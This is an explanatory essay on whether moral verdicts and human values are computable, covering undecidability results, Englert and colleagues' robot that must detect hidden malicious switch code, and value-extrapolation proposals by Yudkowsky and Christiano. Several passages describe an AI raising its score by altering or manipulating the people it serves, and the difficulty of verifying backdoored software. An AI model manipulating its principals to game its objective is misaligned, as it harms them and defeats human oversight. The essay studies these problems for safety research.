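# Can human values and moral judgements be computed?

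## What it means to compute a value or a moral verdict

Human values are computable if a program could work out what people value, or what they ought to do, in a finite number of steps. Whether such a program is possible is a question for both ethics and computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that sorts problems by whether any program can solve them. Logicians founded that branch in the 1930s, and the debate about values relies on a few of their theorems. The debate also draws on decision theory, which studies rational choice, and on social choice theory, which studies how the preferences of many people combine into one ranking.

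Suppose a hospital wants a program that tells a nurse whether she may disclose a patient's diagnosis to a relative who asks for it. The program's verdict would be a normative judgement, meaning a judgement about what is good, right, permitted or required. As a computational problem, the task looks like this:

- Input: a description of the case, in the form of a finite string of characters.
- Output: "permitted" or "not permitted".

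In mathematics, a function pairs each input with a correct output but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. A program is a finite list of instructions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and no program can compute some functions. The distinction matters whether the output is a moral verdict or a number. A utility function, for example, assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In an online forum thread, *Does the Utility Function Halt?*, one commenter reminded the others that a utility function "is a function, not a program".

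A function is computable if one program gives the correct output on every input after finitely many steps. When the output is yes or no, as in the hospital example, each input corresponds to a yes-or-no question, and the family of questions is decidable if one program answers all of them correctly. The definition sets no time limit, so a program that needs a billion years per patient still counts.

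What can be computed in principle doesn't depend on the type of computer. The Turing machine, an imaginary device Alan Turing described in 1936, has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves by at most one cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), the other definitions of computation from that decade are all equivalent to Turing's, and mathematicians uniformly accept that these definitions capture whatever is computable in principle (the Church–Turing thesis). So a problem that has been proved unsolvable by any Turing machine can't be solved in any programming language or on any known computer.

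### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved it undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H takes any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs whether P halts on x. We could then use H to build a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs H to check whether P halts on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

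Patching H with the right answer about D doesn't help, because the patched program is a new H and the same construction yields a new D. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, point out that any attempted H fails on infinitely many inputs, by wrongly predicting that a program will halt, wrongly predicting that it will run forever, or never giving an answer. They also note that many individual programs are easy to judge, even though no single method can be right about all programs. For instance, a program without loops or jumps must halt.

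Running P solves half of the halting problem. If P halts, we will eventually see it halt. If P never halts, we will wait forever, and no amount of waiting will be enough evidence to answer "no". Problems like this are semi-decidable, which means that a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". If one program can confirm every "yes" and another can confirm every "no", the problem is decidable, because we can alternate between running the two and one of them must eventually give an answer.

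A weaker standard lets the program revise its answer. The program can print "runs forever" at once, then simulate P and change the message to "halts" if P stops. It makes at most one revision, and its final answer is always correct. The halting problem is therefore limit-computable, meaning that a program can reach the correct answer after finitely many revisions, without ever signalling that it has made the last one. This is a defect for anyone who has to act on the answer. A nurse who reads "not permitted" on such a program's screen cannot tell whether the verdict is final or will change in an hour or a century.

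Some problems fail even this test, such as whether a given program halts on *every* input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* places this problem one level above the halting problem, so even a machine that could look up the correct answer to any halting question could not decide it. The hospital's auditors would face this problem if they wanted a general test of whether any given verdict program always delivers a verdict.

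### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

The auditors might settle for a tool that reads any verdict program and reports whether it would ever approve a disclosure that the hospital forbids. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a tool. It establishes that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

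No program can always tell whether a verdict program ever approves a forbidden disclosure, because it could then solve the halting problem, which no program can do in general. For any program P and input x, we can write a verdict program Q that runs P on x, whatever case Q receives, and answers "permitted" if that run ends. Q then approves every case, including forbidden disclosures, if P halts on x, and approves nothing if P runs forever. A tool that could tell whether Q ever approves a forbidden disclosure would therefore also tell whether P halts on x.

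The theorem concerns what programs compute, so it doesn't apply to features of their text, such as whether a program is under a thousand lines long, which is trivial to decide. It also concerns arbitrary programs in general, so an engineer who keeps one verdict program simple enough to reason about may well be able to prove that it never approves a forbidden disclosure.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can recognise, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language. The theorem is closely linked to the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proved only truths about programs and settled every statement of the form "P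 halts on x". A program could then decide the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it reached a proof that P halts or a proof that P doesn't.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem is commonly misunderstood as showing that there are truths nobody can prove. The result is always relative to a particular system, and a statement that one system leaves open can be proved in another, if need be by adopting it as an axiom. The theorem also doesn't apply to every useful system. Alfred Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of the real numbers, in their standard first-order forms, are complete and decidable.

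For ethics the consequences are modest. A moral code in the form of axioms falls under the theorem only if it has room for the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and the open statement that Gödel's method then produces is a statement about whole numbers. Whether the code also leaves open anything a nurse might ask is a separate matter. (Logicians call Gödel's open statement "undecidable" too, which invites confusion. One statement that one system fails to settle is a different thing from a family of questions that defeats every program.)

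### Finite tables and single questions

Two elementary facts deflate many arguments in this area.

Any function on a finite set of cases is computable. Suppose the hospital replaces its free-text description with a form of twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is an adult, whether the patient has consented, and whether anyone else is in danger. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. A table listing the correct verdict for each is effectively a program, and looking up a row takes almost no time. This works however subtle the reasons for the verdicts are, as long as every case has a correct verdict. A commenter in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* similarly argued that if the universe has only finitely many possible states, a lookup table computes the utility function.

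The table can exist without anyone having it. For example, the halting problem is undecidable in general, but there are only finitely many Turing machines with five states and two symbols, so some table records which of them halt when they start on a blank tape. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, filled in the whole table, which took a great deal of ingenuity. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs the project's members wrote, each of which recognises one pattern of endless running and reports "unknown" when it fails to find it. The project had a computer-checked proof in July 2024, after two years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) lists the verdict for all 181,385,789 machines that the proof had to consider. Thirteen of them resisted every general technique and needed individual proofs. One result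 is that a five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop.

If a single yes-or-no question has an answer, some trivial program answers it correctly. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halt if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether such a search would end. Yet of two one-line programs, one printing "it halts" and the other "it never halts", one was right all along. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s showed that it was the second. Likewise, if "Is it ever permissible to break a promise to a dying person?" has an answer, either "print yes" or "print no" gives it. However hard such a question is, it is a mistake to call it undecidable in Turing's sense, because undecidability means that no one program correctly answers every case in an infinite family.

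A real hospital will only ever face finitely many cases, which removes the problem of undecidability, but the table of answers would be too large for anyone to fill in or store. If the free-text description is exactly 1,000 characters long and uses only 26 letters and the space, the number of possible inputs has more than 1,400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has roughly eighty. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. A usable program has to be vastly shorter than its table, so it needs a method, and theorems about infinite families are a fair guide, though only a guide, to which methods are available.

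### Numbers, time and memory

The square root of two has endlessly many decimals, so no program can finish printing them. The usual standard therefore requires only an approximation. A program computes a real number if, for any margin of error the user chooses, it stops and gives a fraction within that margin of the number.

The guarantee makes the definition demanding. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define a sum by adding 1/2ⁿ for each program n that halts when given its own text as input. A computer can produce totals that rise towards this sum by running more of the programs for longer. But it cannot calculate how close the totals are to the true sum, because a close enough estimate would reveal which of the first thousand programs halt, or the first million. The sum is therefore limit-computable but not computable.

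A guaranteed approximation is usually enough for practical choices. If one treatment is worth 0.75 on a welfare scale and another is worth 0.70, estimates accurate to within 0.01 show which is better. Exact ties are harder, because a program that can only compute ever finer estimates of the two values can keep narrowing the possible difference without ever confirming that it is zero.

Some computable problems take far more steps to solve than others. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers share a factor in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller one. All known methods for deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n chessboard search a number of cases that grows at least exponentially with the size of the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses this contrast between two decidable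 problems to explain why a theory of computational complexity is necessary.

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, as a completed Sudoku can. No tractable method is known for any NP-hard problem. Whether one could exist is the "P versus NP" question, which Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, treated as still open at the end of November 2026. NP-hardness sets a minimum difficulty but no maximum, so the halting problem is also NP-hard.

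### Five questions, four views

"Can a machine compute the right answer?" combines at least five questions, and people have often credited a writer who settled one with settling the rest.

A moral question may not have a right answer. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for some children, and the only alternative is a track where it will badly injure several workers. Englert and colleagues hold that no choice here is absolutely right. If they are correct, no program can compute the absolutely right choice in this case.

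A problem may have an answer even if nobody has specified it, meaning stated it precisely enough for a machine to follow or a tester to test against. The person who opened the thread *Does the Utility Function Halt?* imagined running a description of the universe through a "Morality Modeling Language" that returns a score. One reply asked what this language does. Until somebody can answer that, the problem of computing the score remains unspecified.

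A value can be clearly specified and still not be computable, as an example from another reply in the thread shows. If there are infinitely many possible universes and a finite string can describe each one, we can number them. Suppose a universe is worth one dollar if its number describes a Turing machine that halts, and nothing if it describes one that doesn't. Every such universe then has a definite value, but no program can compute that value for all of them. This is an absurd thing to care about, so it is fair to object to using the example to prove anything about human values.

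The time a computation takes also matters. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar where ingredients that are delicious alone may be revolting together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads. Tasting one per second would take about 34 years, and each additional ingredient would double that time.

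The last question is whether anyone can check the result. In 1900, a program that just printed "the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never halts" would have given the correct answer instantly, with almost no computation, but nobody alive could have confirmed it.

The main positions in the debate differ largely over where the difficulty lies. Englert and colleagues argue that some moral verdicts are undecidable for any machine, using the example of a robot that must judge whether the software controlling a railway switch is safe. A second view is that human values are a definite computation, so there is a fact about what it would output even if it would take far too long for anyone to run. Others, including Stenseke, see time and memory as the real limit. They argue that most of the problems posed by the major ethical theories are intractable, so a machine must settle for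 less than the ideal. The last view is that nobody can write human values down as rules, so the difficulty arises before there is any program to run.

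## The view that some moral verdicts are undecidable for any machine

Englert and colleagues devised the example of the robot that must judge railway software in response to proposals to program the laws of war into lethal autonomous weapons, which some promoters expected to behave better than soldiers. War is full of hopeless choices and missing information, but these defeat soldiers too. They therefore looked for a harder case, in which one option is plainly right and all the information is available, yet no computer can reliably pick it.

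### Four dilemmas

The argument starts with a trolley that will hit either children or workers, where no choice is absolutely right. The story is then changed until one choice is absolutely right.

In the next version, the trolley is rolling towards an empty track. A notorious villainess stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workers, and you are too far away to do anything except shoot her. Unknown to you, she is having a change of heart and will let the trolley pass. The right choice is not to shoot, but only because of a free decision that you cannot predict. A further version removes free will from the story by having her pull the lever when the switch is too rusty to move. Shooting her would again injure her needlessly, but this time what you don't know about is the rust.

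No observer, human or robot, could reliably get these two cases right, because a rusty switch looks just like a working one from where the observer stands. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), a paper about when known facts settle a question, gives the general reason. If two complete situations agree on all the known facts but call for opposite answers, the answer can't follow from those facts.

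In the last dilemma, a crew repairs the switch and installs automatic controls. The engineer who wrote the software turns out to be the villainess, who says she has reformed. She may have hidden an instruction that sends a trolley onto a track closed for repairs, perhaps on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. She delivers the device in person and hands over the full source code. A robot guard must read the code and decide whether to detain her. If the software never sends a trolley onto a closed track, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. If some input would make it do so, the robot must keep her in custody. The right verdict depends only on the code, so the robot has all the information that determines it.

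Hidden instructions of this kind exist. Englert and colleagues mention the Michelangelo virus, which became visible only on a particular date, and the pictures of the engineering team that Apple hid in the Macintosh SE. They also give a military version of the dilemma, in which terrorists have sabotaged the autopilots of some self-driving convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, read the software and must use deadly force if, and only if, it is malicious.

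### Why no robot is always right

The proof that no robot can do this job in every case shows that such a robot could also solve the halting problem. The construction behind Rice's theorem is almost enough. It produces software that runs an arbitrary program and does the forbidden thing once that program halts. But this software might run forever, and a robot could fairly reject a railway control that hangs. The proof therefore adds a promise from the engineer that her software finishes within c·n + c steps on any input of n symbols, where c is a fixed number that she states. Software that keeps this promise always halts, but the robot's job remains undecidable.

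Their Proposition 10 establishes that it hasn't. No program can decide, for every fast program and every marked instruction in it, whether some input leads the program to execute that instruction. For the proof, take any program B and any input y, and build switch software A that works like this:

1. A carries B and y inside it as fixed text.
2. When a sequence of n signals arrives, A simulates B on y for n steps, ticking off one signal per step.
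3. If B has halted by then, A runs the harmful instruction and sends the trolley onto the closed track.
4. If B is still running, A leaves the switch alone and stops.

A is fast because it simulates only as many steps as there are signals, and each step takes limited work. If B halts on y after T steps, every sequence of T or more signals triggers the harm, but if B never halts on y, no sequence does. A is therefore malicious if and only if B halts on y, so a robot that judged all switch software correctly would decide the halting problem.

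Ordinary testing wouldn't help much. Suppose B is the record-holding five-state Turing machine, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. The software built from B behaves perfectly on every sequence of signals shorter than that, and the first harmful sequence takes up about six megabytes.

The moral principle in this dilemma, that the robot should release the innocent engineer and hold the saboteur, is simple and undisputed. The robot fails because it cannot determine a fact about software. Most moral verdicts depend on facts, so a defender can argue that the result is still relevant to ethics. If a theory judges actions by their consequences, its verdicts depend on what will happen, and in a world full of computers, that depends partly on what programs do. The moral verdict is then at least as hard to compute as the fact it depends on.

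Englert and colleagues also note that most ways of sorting finite strings into two classes are undecidable, because there are uncountably many sortings but only countably many programs. Applied to ethics, this means that most possible assignments of "permitted" and "not permitted" to case descriptions are uncomputable. The point is weaker than it looks because finite texts are countable too, so nobody could state most of these moral codes in any language, let alone follow them.

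### What the robot can still do

By Proposition 10, every robot fails on some programs, but these differ from robot to robot. No program is misjudged by every robot, since either a robot that always says "release" or one that always says "detain" will be right about it. Englert and colleagues accept that the bad cases might be rare and contrived, but add that "rare" is hard to define because the share of bad cases among infinitely many programs depends on how one encodes the programs.

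The proof also relies on unlimited memory and input. A real switch controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Because that number is finite, a program could in principle check every state the controller can reach for a harmful one, and the only obstacle is the computing time and memory required.

If input is unlimited, the rules of the dilemma can count software as malicious even when it could never do harm in practice. Some six-state Turing machines halt only after more steps than the observable universe has atoms. If the engineer builds her software around one of these, a harmful sequence of signals exists, but no railway could ever send it. It is hard to see why she should stay in custody for that, so the verdict that the robot can't compute differs from the one a decent guard would want.

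The robot can eventually detect any malicious software, but it cannot always confirm that safe software is safe. It can run the software on every sequence of signals in order of length. Each run ends, so if a harmful sequence exists, the robot will reach it. Malice is therefore semi-decidable. If the software is safe, the search never ends. A robot that holds the engineer for as long as the search lasts will never let malicious software through, but it will also never release an innocent engineer. It can release some innocent engineers by searching for proofs of safety at the same time. Some safe programs will still have no proof in whatever formal system the robot uses, since otherwise the two searches together would decide every case, which is impossible.

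Whether this default is cautious depends on whom one is worried about. It puts the workers on the track ahead of the engineer, whereas criminal courts that presume innocence set the opposite default. But the dilemma treats letting the engineer go and installing her software as one decision, and a sensible railway would separate them. It could let her go and refuse the software until somebody proves it safe. The paper recommends something close to this for regulating intelligent machines. Producers would supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is decidable, so the producer would do the hard work of finding one.

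Such a rule will reject some software that is safe. The same drawback applies to the program proposed in *Goedel Machines*, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Even with unlimited computing power, the program must ignore good changes that it cannot prove to be good.

Another possible solution is to give the robot a deadline. It might search for thirty days and release the engineer if it has found nothing by then. Any procedure halts if it has a timer and a default answer, so the robot will always deliver a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong. Englert and colleagues deliberately gave their robot unlimited time and point out that a limit only makes its task harder. They claim that no machine is always right, and a timer doesn't refute that. It is a much stronger objection to an argument that a machine may never answer.

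### Passamonti's drone

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes that kind of argument about machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up instead of receiving them from a programmer. He restates moral problems as "constrained algorithmic moral questions", a form suited to a Turing machine, and imagines a Moral Checking Machine to deal with them. Because of the halting problem, he argues, such a machine is not guaranteed to settle every question. He concludes that bottom-up machines can't reason morally as people do and aren't moral agents. In his example, a military drone's target is sheltering behind human shields. The drone may fail to decide between its options, whereas a human operator, he claims, always decides. He grants that some moral decisions are computable.

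The argument from Turing's theorem to the drone doesn't work as it stands. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular program runs forever, and a drone's designers can choose a program that always stops. Learned systems are often designed in a way that guarantees they stop. For example, a standard neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on an input of a given size, however difficult the moral question is.

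The railway dilemma avoids this gap because the thing that the robot has to judge is itself a program, and the engineer could have put any computation at all inside it. A target behind human shields isn't a program. The drone has to weigh things like the number of civilians, the importance of the target and the chance of a miss, and these may be terribly hard to estimate or compare. To show that the family of such questions is undecidable, Passamonti would need a reduction like the one in Proposition 10, turning arbitrary programs into battlefield situations. (He calls moral reasoning "computationally intractable" for these machines, but an argument from the halting problem would have to show that it is undecidable.)

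The contrast with the human operator is weaker still. Operators always decide because time runs out. Someone who hesitates until the target has driven off has in effect held fire, and by that standard a drone instructed to "hold fire if there is no verdict within ten seconds" also always decides. A drone that acts on a timer and not on a moral reason raises a serious worry about moral agency, but that worry applies just as much to an operator who acts on a hunch at the last second, and it does not depend on Turing's undecidability result.

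### Whether people escape the same limit

Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a human guard in the robot's place. If a Turing machine can reproduce everything the guard's judgement can do, the guard will also fail on some software, and the limit is not specific to machines.

The best-known argument that people escape this limit comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994. *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016) summarises Lucas's claim as that a machine cannot establish the truth of its own Gödel sentence, while humans have no such limitation. Suppose that some machine outputs everything a certain mathematician can prove. The machine corresponds to a formal system, F, and Gödel's method produces a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. The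 mathematician has followed this reasoning, so she knows that G is true, which F can't prove. F therefore doesn't capture everything she can prove, and the same goes for any other machine.

The reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F, a complete description of her own mathematical thinking, is consistent. She may never have seen such a description, and it might be far too long for her to tell whether it is consistent. She also makes mistakes. *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* (2008), a summary of a conference discussion, includes a blunt version of this reply, that Gödel's theorems can't be applied to humans because humans err and are therefore inconsistent. This goes a little too far, since people who contradict themselves usually notice and take something back. But Lucas and Penrose's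 argument requires the mathematician to know that she is consistent, and ordinary human fallibility is enough to put that knowledge in doubt. The security company Pentera, in a blog series on the limits of AI, lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and David Chalmers among the argument's critics.

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, arguing that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. According to *Hypercomputation*, he did not believe that his theorem limited human reasoning. In *The Ethics of Logic*, Barcsák (2025) considers a third possibility, a mind that doesn't know its own consistency, and asks whether using formal systems brings ethical commitments. By Gödel's argument, a human guard who reasons without error is either more than a machine or unable to confirm that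 some safe software is safe, and the theorem doesn't settle which.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that the human contribution lies in choosing new axioms. It starts from a proposal by Turing for getting around incompleteness. Take a formal system, add the statement that the system is consistent as a new axiom, and repeat the step with the stronger system that results, continuing even beyond the first infinite series of steps. If one chooses the steps well, every true statement that some checkable property holds for all whole numbers becomes provable at some stage. "This switch software is safe" is such a statement, because the guard can check any one sequence of signals by running it, and the sequences can be numbered. Every safe program therefore has a proof of its safety at some stage. The steps carry labels, and no Turing machine can always tell which labels are valid, so choosing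 how to continue is not mechanical, even though adding each axiom is.

The paper infers that AI systems need human judgement from outside. The mathematics shows that a fixed set of rules needs some outside input to settle every such question, but not that people can provide it. Turing's proof constructs the right label for a given statement so that recognising the label as valid amounts to recognising that the statement is true. So a guard who couldn't tell whether the software was safe would be no better at picking the right label.

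### From Gödel's theorem to ethics

Some writers argue directly from Gödel's incompleteness theorem to morality. (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* introduces an essay by the philosopher Elad Uzan, who suggests that because of Gödel's work, deciding what is right will always be a human burden, whatever AI can do. Such extensions have a long tradition, and *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* mentions that the French intellectual Régis Debray applied the theorem to politics.

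Gödel's theorem does not apply to a moral code without enough arithmetic. *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026) describes a formal system of religious law that deliberately leaves out unrestricted arithmetic. It works with a closed range of cases and simple rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this ruling follows". Provided that the axioms and the rule engine are complete for that range, the system can derive a ruling for every admissible question. This does not establish whether the rulings are right or what happens to a question from outside the range.

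Even where the theorem applies, the statement it leaves undecided is about numbers. Showing that a moral question is undecided too requires a principle that links the two, such as "release the engineer exactly if her software is safe". Englert and colleagues supply that link. An argument from incompleteness to the limits of ethics in general needs one for moral questions unrelated to software, and the analogy alone doesn't provide it. Constantinescu (2026), in *Sunt mașinile algoritmice asemenea minților morale umane?*, also starts from Gödel, but the case against moral machines there is Aristotelian. It holds that machines lack virtue and practical wisdom and so cannot act from moral motives, an argument that doesn't depend on arithmetic being incomplete.

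Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, defines good and bad actions in terms of Turing machines. Baek admits that Gödel's theorem is "a crackpot's favorite" but thinks it has real applications to moral philosophy. The underlying idea is that free people are unpredictable in the way that running programs are, and that a racist wrongs people by reducing them to a fixed set of stereotypes. Baek models a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine" and a bad action as a specific machine purported to solve the halting problem. Baek then derives from Rice's theorem that no program can decide that a good action is good, although a program can decide that a bad action is bad.

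The derivation fails because every Turing machine is a specific one. "Arbitrary" describes how a mathematician picks a machine in a proof, not a property that only some machines have. The asymmetry between good and bad is also doubtful. If a program correctly decides which actions are bad, swapping its two outputs gives a program that decides which are not bad. Badness could therefore be decidable and goodness undecidable only if some actions are neither good nor bad.

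*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) uses the same theorem more modestly. It proposes that instructors, after proving Rice's theorem, ask students which current products make claims that, taken at face value, would require deciding a non-trivial property of arbitrary programs. Its candidates include automated code review, content moderation and verifying that an AI system is aligned. A vendor who promises to check only programs written in a restricted form may still be able to keep the promise.

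## The view that human values are a definite computation, however long

The number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is a definite whole number, though no computer could finish counting them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, uses this comparison to explain the appeal of the second view, that human values are definite in the same way. On this view, what people already have in their heads determines an answer to each moral question, even if working it out would take longer than anyone has. Engineers could then direct a machine to the computation without being able to carry it out themselves.

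### A question that people cannot print out

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with an AI told to "Do what I want". Suppose it scores the world by how much of the wanted thing exists and how strongly its programmer wants it. Twenty units of something wanted weakly score 20, and thirty units of something wanted strongly score 60. The AI then gets the highest score by altering the programmer to crave something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and making lots of it. A rule against altering the programmer would be hard to keep, because even talking to people changes them.

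Yudkowsky explains the mistake with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculator computes what 2 + 3 is, so it can get the answer wrong. The second computes what it will itself display when someone presses the same keys, so any answer it displays is correct, whether 5 or 5,000. The flawed AI is like the second calculator, because any desire it creates in the programmer becomes the right one to satisfy.

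He argues that people resemble the first. When they wonder what is right, they are asking a fixed question, which includes "What will save my people?", "How can we all have more fun?" and about a thousand other things. Moral arguments can change their values, and even what they accept as a moral argument, but all these changes come from one starting point. People can't state the question in full, just as a calculator that can't see its own circuits couldn't print out the sum it was built to do. They would like an AI to find the question in their brains and answer it.

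A well-defined problem can still be uncomputable, as the halting problem is. The usual reason for thinking human values are computable is that a brain is a finite physical object, so a large enough computer could presumably reproduce its thinking. But even if the thinking is computable, the answers may not be, because people can ask questions that no amount of thinking would settle.

It is also unclear which question a brain's computation answers. A calculator that displays 6 when someone presses 2, + and 3 could be a broken adding machine or a working multiplying machine with the wrong label on a key. The manufacturer's design settles which it is. Nobody designed the brain to a specification, so when two people disagree about a moral case after long thought, the physical facts may not settle whether one of them has miscalculated or they were asking different questions.

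### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already outlined a procedure for deriving answers from human brains. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone and to much harder choices, proposing that a powerful AI should do what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they want to be. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree.

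Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that turns facts about Fred's brain into a volition, but he leaves the procedure unspecified. He notes that calling a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not guarantee that it extrapolates Fred's volition, since a program with that name could model a potted plant in Fred's place and decode the waving of its leaves.

He does say how to tell when an extrapolation is going badly, using three rough measures:

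- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now.

The larger these are, the less weight the wish carries, and they weaken positive instructions faster than prohibitions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fair reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI mustn't guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. The 2004 proposal therefore doesn't assume that the computation always produces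 an answer.

### Christiano's hypothetical person

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, tried to replace the unspecified procedure with mathematics. The underlying idea appears in the essay *Indirect decision theory*, which defines the utility of a possible world as how good the essay's author would judge that world to be after idealised reflection, a hypothetical process in which people think longer, know more and revise their values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the general approach, in which designers specify a process for finding values instead of the values themselves.

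The definition in Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, works roughly like this:

1. Researchers record detailed brain-imaging data from one person.
2. They define H as the model that a brute-force search through possible models would pick as the explanation of the data. H describes mathematically how that person would respond to any experience. Nobody has to run the search, since the definition only needs to fix what it would find.
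3. They define T, an idealised computer without limits. A version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do.
4. They define what would happen if H sat down at T. The hypothetical person could create pleasant surroundings, add copies of themselves or other people for company, simulate whole worlds and think for as long as they liked.
5. The process ends with a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

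An AI's own choices help determine U, even though a definition has already fixed that number. In the forum thread *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explained that the people inside the hypothetical can simulate the AI and watch how it reasons. They can then choose a high number if they approve of what it does and a low one if they don't.

The trick with the iron atoms doesn't work on this definition, because H comes from data that researchers have already recorded, so altering the programmer afterwards doesn't change U. The definition also gives the view a concrete form. If the hypothetical person eventually gives a number, a program that followed the definition would print that number and stop, although no physical computer could complete the run.

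Christiano didn't expect the AI to complete the computation, but he hoped that it would reason about U as people do. We can be fairly confident that a decent person with unlimited time to think wouldn't reward torture, and an AI that can follow any reasoning we can follow would reach the same conclusion.

One participant in the thread tested this hope by changing step 1. Instead of the brain data, the AI gets a cryptographic hash of the data, a short scrambled fingerprint that only an enormous search could turn back into the original. The definition adds that search as its first step, so H and U stay the same. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that torture probably lowers U. An AI that had only the formal definition and couldn't break the hash would not know this. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI unable to follow the human reasoning could notice how well humans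 predict one another and borrow their models, or ask them. The participant doubted both ideas, because the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow from human models, and asking wouldn't help much while nobody knows how to formalise what "torture" means. The example shows at least that a definition can specify a number exactly and still be useless to whoever has to act on it.

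Christiano claimed that the scheme was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Later versions

A person alone with an infinite computer is hard to predict and may reach peculiar conclusions. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first report of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, therefore uses people in ordinary surroundings. Most of the report is about getting an AI to say honestly what it knows. Assuming this works, the report describes a chain of delegation. A person today can't judge the far future, so they name someone better placed to do it, such as a slightly later version of themselves in a future where the AI has kept them safe. That person can name someone else, and so on, and the last person in the chain does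 the judging.

The AI might find it easier to manipulate future people into being pleased than to serve them well. To remove this incentive, the report has a judge in one possible future evaluate a different one by asking the AI what it predicts will happen there. The AI then can't raise a future's score by making its inhabitants easy to please. The report acknowledges that the judge may have different preferences from anyone in the world they evaluate, and that reasoning properly about such alternative futures may remain an open problem.

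The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is defined in pure mathematics. In the formal version by Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, a computer first generates a large block of random data, called the question. After an interval of, say, a day, the user stores another block, called the answer. The same random data are unlikely to occur anywhere else by accident, so a formula can locate the user by finding that block. The definition then uses the answer the user would have stored if the question had been a different text, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions. The user gives that answer as mathematics, and the AI tries to choose an action that scores well.

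The answer may contain another question of the same kind. A user who has made a little progress in a day can pass notes to a counterfactual self, who starts the same day with those notes and passes on better ones. Repeating this can make a single day equivalent to thousands of years of work. If every answer leads only to another question, however, the chain yields no score, and Leake and Persson's formula gives no weight to an answer that doesn't evaluate to anything.

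QACI is definite in a weaker sense than Christiano's scheme. To locate the data, the formula covers all the programs that always halt and might extract the data from a universe, with more weight on simple and fast ones. The set of such programs is well defined, but no program can tell in every case whether a given program belongs to it. So a computer couldn't obtain the score by following the formula line by line, even with unlimited time.

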